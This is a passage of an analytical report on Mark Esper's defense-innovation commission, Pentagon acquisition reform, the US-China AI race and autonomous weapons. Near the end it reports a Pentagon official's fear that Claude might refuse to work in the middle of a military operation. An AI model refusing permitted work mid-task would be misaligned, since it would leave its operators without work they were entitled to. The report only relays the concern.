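The final report includes eight case studies of successes. One begins in 2019, when the Pentagon grounded the small Chinese-made drones that Army units had been buying before deployments to Syria and Afghanistan. The Army needed a replacement that would fit in a rucksack. With DIU's help, it sought proposals from more than thirty companies outside its usual suppliers, tested five finalists at Fort Benning, and received more than 1,000 systems in less than three years. That was quick for the Pentagon, though in 2024 Ukraine was buying about as many first-person-view drones, which are simpler, every six hours.

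In another case, US Northern Command, which defends North America, asked DIU in 2017 for software that could combine its intelligence and help commanders compare responses to a threat. DIU had the bidders work with live data instead of writing long proposals, and the command's staff then told the winner what to fix in each release. In July 2023 the company won a three-year, $61 million contract, and a month later a private-equity firm announced that it was buying the company. The software worked and the vendor survived, but the contract came six years after the first request.

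All eight cases began before the interim report, under the rules the commission wanted to change. They are evidence that the commission's methods can work, but also that determined officials could already do quite a lot without new laws. Esper and James partly conceded this in The Hill, where they complained that officials avoid using powers Congress has given them because nobody rewards speed.

### Results and credit

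McNamara and colleagues wrote that by November 2023 the Pentagon or Congress had at least partly carried out six of the ten recommendations. This count was generous, since many of the actions they listed were sections of House or Senate bills that had not become law. The Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (2024), a slide deck from October, labels two of these "Not in final bill". One would have helped small-business research projects move into production, and the other was a $20 million pilot program.

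The clearest example of the commission's influence is modest. In September 2023, the Navy's acquisition chief cited the commission when choosing one office, for integrated warfare systems, to test portfolio management. The commission had wanted five offices across the Pentagon to test it.

DIU also moved up, and further than the commission had asked, because Lloyd Austin had it report directly to him. But he did this the week before the interim report came out. Esper and James had made their proposal public in The Hill about four weeks earlier, and Austin may well have decided by then.

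Most of the credit for progress on budget reform probably belongs elsewhere. Congress had set up its own commission on Pentagon budgeting, with Lord as vice chair, according to Federal Times' *Capitol Hill commission urges overhaul of Pentagon budget planning* (2023). That commission also recommended merging budget lines. Defense Daily reported that Hicks, then deputy secretary, told the Pentagon to adopt whatever it could of that commission's advice in the near term. The Atlantic Council's 2024 slides showed little other progress on its three budget proposals, except that Senate appropriators supported merging lines but wanted the Pentagon to consult them first.

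The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 required the Pentagon to modernize its requirements process. Lofgren was by then working for the Senate committee that had drafted a version of this provision, so the commission may have had some influence. The biggest changes came under Trump, as Steckler (2026) describes in the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. In 2025 the Pentagon abolished JCIDS and began replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who control a whole group of programs. The authorization act for fiscal 2026 included parts of two acquisition-reform bills, the House's SPEED Act and the Senate's FoRGED Act.

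The 2025 overhaul resembles the commission's proposals but goes further. The commission had asked for a trial of portfolios and a simpler JCIDS, while the Pentagon adopted portfolios everywhere and scrapped JCIDS. The resemblance is weak evidence that the commission caused the overhaul, because the many earlier studies of defense acquisition had all reached much the same findings and recommendations, according to a 2011 Army history that Steckler quotes.

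He also sees risks in the overhaul. A portfolio executive's office has to handle contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity, which used to be spread among several teams, and the Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. Central control also does not guarantee good results. One office has run the F-35 fighter program for three services since 2001, and the program has had over a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

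### Objections

Narrow budget lines are one way Congress makes sure the Pentagon spends money as lawmakers intended. If the Pentagon could merge those lines and move funds more freely, Congress would lose some control. In return, the commission proposed giving congressional staff direct access to current program data. The proposal has some merit. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that House appropriators had demanded a line-by-line account of spending from an organization that was supposed to experiment. He left feeling as though he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". But lawmakers would have to trust the Pentagon to provide the data, and in October 2025 Hegseth ordered staff to send all communication with Congress through a single office.

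The objection that testing was weakened applies more to what the Pentagon did later than to the commission, which asked for more experiments and shared test facilities. Still, awarding a production contract sixty days after an exercise leaves little time to find out whether a product works under enemy jamming. The Switchblade attack drone did badly in Ukraine because of jamming, and Steckler blames limits in its early testing. He reports that the May 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office removed nearly 74 percent of its staff and 80 percent of its budget, while Kane and Chaudhry put the staff cut at half.

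On June 23, 2023, thirteen investors and technology executives wrote to Austin to endorse the commission's work, and singled out its recommendations on DIU, private capital, incentives and the bridge fund. Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons firms, donors tied to industry-friendly Atlantic Council report* (2023) pointed out that the signers' companies stood to gain from all four. It also found that the nine companies with industry commissioners had given the Atlantic Council between $810,000 and $1,625,000 the year before, and that eight of them sponsored the commission.

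Two of the signers, Doug Philippone of Snowpoint Ventures and Mark Brunner of Primer, also sat on the commission, and a third, Michael Brown, ran DIU until 2022. Epirus, on whose board Esper has served, was a sponsor. Such overlap is not unusual. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* describes industry leaders taking a larger part in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake.

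Richard Davidson, an Atlantic Council spokesperson, told Responsible Statecraft that donors generally have to accept the council's independence, that the subject required people with practical experience, and that the authors alone decided what the report contained. The last point is somewhat at odds with Esper and James publicizing the commissioners' unanimous support.

This is a reason to trust some of the recommendations more than others, though it doesn't make them wrong. The proposals to add $20 billion for purchases and make venture-owned firms eligible for grants deserve the most suspicion, because they would directly benefit people on the commission, including investors like Esper. The proposal to merge budget lines deserves less, since the congressional commission wanted it too. Esper promoted portfolios and budget flexibility in both articles, and it counts slightly in his favor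 that neither was among the four recommendations named in the letter. Responsible Statecraft's emphasis on his past at Raytheon is less convincing, because several of the proposals would help new companies compete with Raytheon.

### Military AI in 2026

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer at the research group GovAI, studied what slows the spread of AI through the American military. He used autonomous drones as his main case and found eight kinds of barrier: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, manufacturing, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The commission dealt mainly with bureaucracy and politics, and to some extent with manufacturing.

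His evidence on bureaucracy supports the commission. Hicks's Replicator program had no budget line of its own. The services paid for it and insisted on using their existing contracting arrangements. A committee of the services chose the Switchblade, which cost about $100,000 each. One office then managed the aircraft while another managed its munition. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were a key reason for its disappointing results.

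The LUCAS attack drone shows how soon a weapon can reach combat when funding arrives quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, copied it from Iran's Shahed. The company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 through a Pentagon program for fielding promising technology faster, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The program serves much the same purpose as the commission's bridge fund, but it dates from 2022 and so did not result from the final report.

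But the claim that America has no innovation problem is too strong for small autonomous drones. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on a drone's own hardware perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Even with better budgeting, the military can't buy a reliable product that nobody has made yet, and it can't quickly replace the Chinese companies that supply many of the batteries and other parts American drones need.

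Software has spread faster, at least where it speeds up existing work. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to the Maven system had raised it to 5,000. Steckler doubts that this is a transformation, because the bombing of Iran has brought little strategic success.

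His best evidence against the commission's approach is about what happens after the military buys a technology. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apaches could handle. Units began leaving the Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the program going until 2025, partly because officers had no good way to report that it was failing. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The Navy already had the software, and a new budget process would not have resolved those doubts.

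## Interviews on the AI race, autonomous weapons and defense start-ups

In a July 2023 interview for Semafor's *Ex-Pentagon chief* (2023), Esper said that AI would change the military, the media and much else, and that the United States had to "get there first and then we need to dominate that space". He expected "an ongoing race for dominance" lasting decades, and wanted America to run it with other Western democracies. Semafor contrasted this with the race to build the atomic bomb, in which the first country to succeed was the clear winner.

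The idea of a race with no finish is hard to reconcile with the idea of getting there first, because there is no endpoint to reach and the country that leads this year may not lead next year. An ongoing race is more realistic, but it does not fit easily with the many years of advantage that Esper promised the winner in his 2019 speech. Four days before the interview, on the Aspen Security Forum panel *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023), he said that whoever got there first would dominate warfare "for some period of time", which could be almost any length of time.

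### The three-to-one claim

Esper also argued, in Semafor's paraphrase, that China was outspending the United States on AI by three to one. Estimates from the company Scale AI in the same article allow a rough check of this claim, putting AI at 1–2 percent of the Chinese military's budget and 0.1–0.2 percent of the Pentagon's.

| | Military budget, 2023 | Share spent on AI | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
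| China (announced budget) | about $225 billion | 1–2% | $2.25–4.5 billion |
| Pentagon | about $816 billion | 0.1–0.2% | $0.8–1.6 billion |

China spends about 2.8 times as much if the low ends of the two ranges are compared with each other, and likewise the high ends, so Esper's figure is about right if Scale AI's figures are correct. But the same ranges allow any ratio from 1.4 to 5.5. China also spends more on its military than it announces, and using the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of $296 billion raises the ratio from 2.8 to 3.6.

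The Chinese percentage is the least reliable number, because Beijing does not publish what its military spends on AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021, from Chinese purchasing records, that the total was more than $1.6 billion a year, which could mean the two militaries spend roughly the same amount. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, told Congress that month that AI was "China's Apollo project". His company prepares data for training AI models and sells its services to the Pentagon, so it gains if Congress thinks the Pentagon is falling behind.

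The ratio also leaves out private money. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2023 at $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, nearly nine to one in America's favor. Chinese state funds narrow that gap but probably don't close it. Esper was almost certainly wrong if he meant the two countries' total investment, but he may have been right if he meant investment by their militaries. In that case the problem is again adoption, because American companies had the technology and the Pentagon was not buying much of it.

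### Who leads in 2026

Esper told the Aspen audience that America was ahead of China but not moving fast enough. Semafor reported that the United States led in AI for language, while China was close to leading in military uses of AI for surveillance and images. Esper attributed China's progress in those areas to the Communist Party's spying on its own people.

In late 2026, America still leads in AI but hardly dominates. In June, David Sacks, until recently the White House's "AI czar", put the lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). A small lead helps his case against regulation, but the figure is believable.

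The American lead in chips is longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under license was still the second-tier H200, and Washington had just restricted their use of advanced chips in data centers abroad.

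China could close a six-to-nine-month gap with an American model before American troops get to use it, because the Pentagon can take longer than that to give a single system security approval. This supports Esper's complaint about slow adoption, but not his belief that arriving first brings a lasting advantage.

### A pause, or a different kind of contest

Semafor contrasted Esper's view with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The letter, published in spring 2023, called for a pause of at least six months on training AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signers wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable. A race makes that harder, because each side has a reason to cut testing short if it thinks the other is.

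"We shouldn't hold it back," Esper said of AI at Aspen. The best reason for his view is that a pause by American companies would not have bound Chinese ones. But his main complaint is that the Pentagon has trouble using what American companies have already built. If that is right, the Pentagon would have lost little from six months without a better model and might have caught up a bit, so he has less reason to oppose a pause than he seems to think.

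Esper also cared about safeguards, and on the same panel he said of ethical guidelines that "we got to get those basics right" before going further. He later said that America had to "move faster and faster", but he did not say whether safeguards or speed should take priority when they conflict. The Pentagon has since chosen speed in its AI strategy of January 2026. Semafor's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* quotes the strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not reliably do what people intend.

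Other critics accept that there is a contest but think "arms race" is the wrong term. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in 2021 that countries were spending far too little on military AI for the term to fit, and Scale AI's percentages support his argument. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a June 2026 podcast, looked at why the two countries have taken different approaches to AI. If they want different things from it, it makes little sense to describe them as racing toward the same goal.

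An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argued that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to the military that deploys them fastest, feeds them operational data and connects them to its command systems. A three-month lead in model quality could then disappear quickly.

Esper already held much of this view in 2023, when he told Semafor, as his commission had, that the Pentagon's problem is adopting new technology. He has not gone on to conclude that reaching the next technology first is worth rather little to a military that is slow to use it.

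Esper and The Cipher Brief both make Chinese adoption sound easier than it probably is. Beijing can order companies to help its military, but it has serious purchasing problems of its own. In October 2023, three months after the Semafor interview, it dismissed its defense minister, Li Shangfu, who had previously run the military's weapons buying. The Communist Party later expelled him for bribery.

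### Limits on weapons

The Aspen panel was about arms control, which Esper favored more for nuclear weapons than for AI. He expected China to have 1,000 deployed nuclear weapons by 2030 and around 1,500 by 2035, up from a few hundred several years earlier, and said Washington still did not know why China was expanding its arsenal. He saw "a lot of merit" in bringing China into New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, mainly because its inspections and reports would have given Washington more information about China's forces. China was not interested, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

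Esper warned against "hard and fast rules" on AI. For a ship's defense against incoming missiles, he accepted a person "on the loop", who watches the weapon and can step in, and he cited the Navy's automatic Phalanx gun as an example. For nuclear decisions, he wanted a person "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system takes it.

This is sensible for defending a warship at sea, where an incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds and there are usually few civilians nearby. But Esper then suggested using AI to search the Pentagon's data, about 20 terabytes a day by his figure, for signs that an enemy was preparing a nuclear attack, and to speed up the American response. A president with ten minutes to respond to an attack reported by a machine is still in the loop, but depends heavily on the machine being right. Esper introduced the idea by mentioning that Red Cell was an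 AI-based firm with a lot of defense work.

He thought treaties could not keep up with AI and wanted an alternative that could, but he did not name one. Anja Manuel, the forum's director, thought governments should negotiate anyway. She said the first real arms control treaty came in 1963, 17 years after the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's top arms control official, conceded that governments could not yet verify limits on AI.

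Both sides can find support in later events. Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, so China is at least willing to talk about limits. But he described the agreement in two ways, as involving humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as involving them in launching any "major military operation". A drone that picks its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would violate the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

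### The infantryman and the machine

Esper made his most direct argument for autonomous weapons in March 2026, about a month into the war with Iran, at an event described in Axios' *I don't think it's near an end any time soon*. He acknowledged that people worry about civilian casualties, but said that if an autonomous system proves less likely than a 19-year-old infantryman to kill a civilian, "then why not employ that tool?"

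The argument has some force, since soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they sometimes shoot because waiting could get them killed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a machine with no need to protect itself could hold its fire until it was surer of the target. Anyone who would reject such a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians has to explain what justifies the additional civilian deaths.

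The argument depends on the "if", though. To show that the condition holds, the Pentagon would have to compare machines and soldiers on the same missions and under the same rules, with jamming, smoke, fighters out of uniform and people trying to surrender. It would need many trials, because wrongful killings are a small share of attacks. If a weapon makes no such mistake in 300 realistic trials, the Pentagon can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The fair comparison may also be with a soldier who has the same sensors and software, who would be harder to outperform than an unaided teenager.

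Esper offered no such evidence and did not claim to have any. He said he did not know whether American forces were using AI in Iran, though he hoped they were. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) had reported earlier that month that they were using Claude.

Even a weapon that passed the test could do more harm overall. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in one attack out of 100, and machines in one out of 200. If machines are cheap enough to carry out ten times as many attacks, they will kill five times as many civilians. They may also make many mistakes at once, because a thousand drones running the same software can all misidentify the same kind of truck. Responsibility for these mistakes is also harder to assign. A court-martial can try an infantryman, but with an autonomous weapon the commander can blame the software and the manufacturer can blame the commander.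 The ethical principles Esper approved in 2020 keep people responsible but don't specify which people.

Pentagon policy already allows part of what he wants. Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and an autonomous weapon can enter service if it passes testing and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. But the directive covers human judgment as well as results, and a commander could have little idea of what a weapon would do next even if its error rate were low.

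The Republic reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants more autonomy for swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles because rivals like China could build the same. Unlike Esper's argument, this one would justify the weapons even if they were no safer for civilians. Esper's condition is more demanding, though it is in some tension with his 2024 advice to deploy systems before the Pentagon is fully confident in them.

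In one of the worst mistakes of the Iran war, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. No one has reported that an autonomous weapon was involved. Press accounts citing US officials, which Newsweek described in November 2026, blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI in targeting. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late that month, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Esper's side could point out that having people in charge did not prevent the strike. But if outdated intelligence was the cause, a fully autonomous weapon using the same intelligence could have hit the same school.

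The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is partly about such weapons. The company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps defense contractors from doing business with it. Michael said on a podcast that he had feared Claude might refuse to work in the middle of an operation, Ma reported. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials asked a federal appeals court in October to rehear Anthropic's case. It does not name Esper among them, and he seems to have made no public comment on the dispute. It would be a hard case for him because he wants the military to have the best AI and also wants technology companies to feel welcome at the Pentagon.

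### Investors and start-ups

He explained that second wish in the November 2025 interview with Tectonic, a defense-technology publication, which appears on his website. He had told Semafor that Silicon Valley used to avoid military work for ideological and business reasons. Now he praised its "180-degree turn" toward defense. His biggest concern was that some venture firms would get frustrated with the government and go "straight to the commercial sector". He put much of the responsibility on Congress and wanted it to change how it appropriates money, avoid government shutdowns and pass defense bills on time.

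So far, investors have put in more money rather than leaving. CNAS's *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026) reports that venture capital firms put roughly $40 billion into defense and dual-use companies (those that also sell to civilians) in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, and that 2026 was on course to break the record. Its author works at a venture firm but still noted that people increasingly call the market overheated. The growth in investment doesn't prove Esper wrong, since investors often put money in years before they learn whether the Pentagon will buy in quantity. Many could leave at once if the orders don't come.

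The Pentagon is trying to provide some orders. *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) reports experts' view that the department's drone competition was part of a wider change in how it buys technology and cultivates start-ups. Politics can slow purchasing, but it can also drive companies away, a risk Esper did not raise with Tectonic. Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who now sits on OpenAI's board, warned that the action against Anthropic could undo decades of work to build trust with Silicon Valley.

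Esper expected the enthusiasm to last. He predicted that start-ups would form partnerships with primes, the large established contractors. A start-up that wins a contract and has to expand production fast would turn to a prime, which already has factory lines, certified workers and experience ordering parts that take a long time to arrive. He said some of this was already happening. Epirus, where he was a board member, had formed one such partnership with General Dynamics in 2021 to put its microwave weapon on an Army vehicle.

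RealClearWire's April 2026 op-ed *A Partnership Blueprint for America’s Defense Industrial Renewal* recommends much the same pairing, but a recommendation isn't evidence that the pairing is becoming more common. The biggest start-ups may not want it. Anduril, for example, which makes drones and other autonomous systems, decided to build its own large factory in Ohio.

All of this depends on continued government spending. In a February 2026 interview with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), one of his former employers, Esper discussed whether the global rise in defense budgets would last.

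### Does his job explain his views?

Semafor pointed out that Esper "has obvious reasons" to want more AI start-ups working with the military, given his job. He also often speaks in sympathetic settings. In American Optimist's *Former Defense Secretary Mark Esper* (2022), he discussed the Pentagon's risk-averse management with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Epirus. Skydio, a drone maker, sponsored the Axios event. He told Tectonic that Red Cell was "basically an AI company", and his example of what AI could do for the military was DEFCON AI, one of Red Cell's start-ups. DEFCON AI makes software for planning military air transport and signed a $5 million contract with the Air Force in November 2022.

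However, Esper said much the same in office. In 2019 he already ranked AI first and blamed slow purchasing on a risk-averse culture. He held these beliefs before he took his later job, so they cannot have come from it, and they may be part of why he took it. A secretary of defense also has an interest, since he wants a bigger budget from Congress, but that interest did not depend on start-ups doing well.

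Esper's record in office is good evidence that he is sincere about AI, China and slow purchasing. It is weaker support for his claim that the Pentagon needs to keep venture investors, which deserves more suspicion because he is now a venture investor himself.

His job may most affect what he leaves out. He told Tectonic that competition among companies would give the Pentagon higher quality at lower cost, and he wondered whether the losing companies would give up on defense. He did not discuss what happens to troops when a start-up's product fails. Semafor brought up Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, whose board included William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and James Mattis, who later became one.
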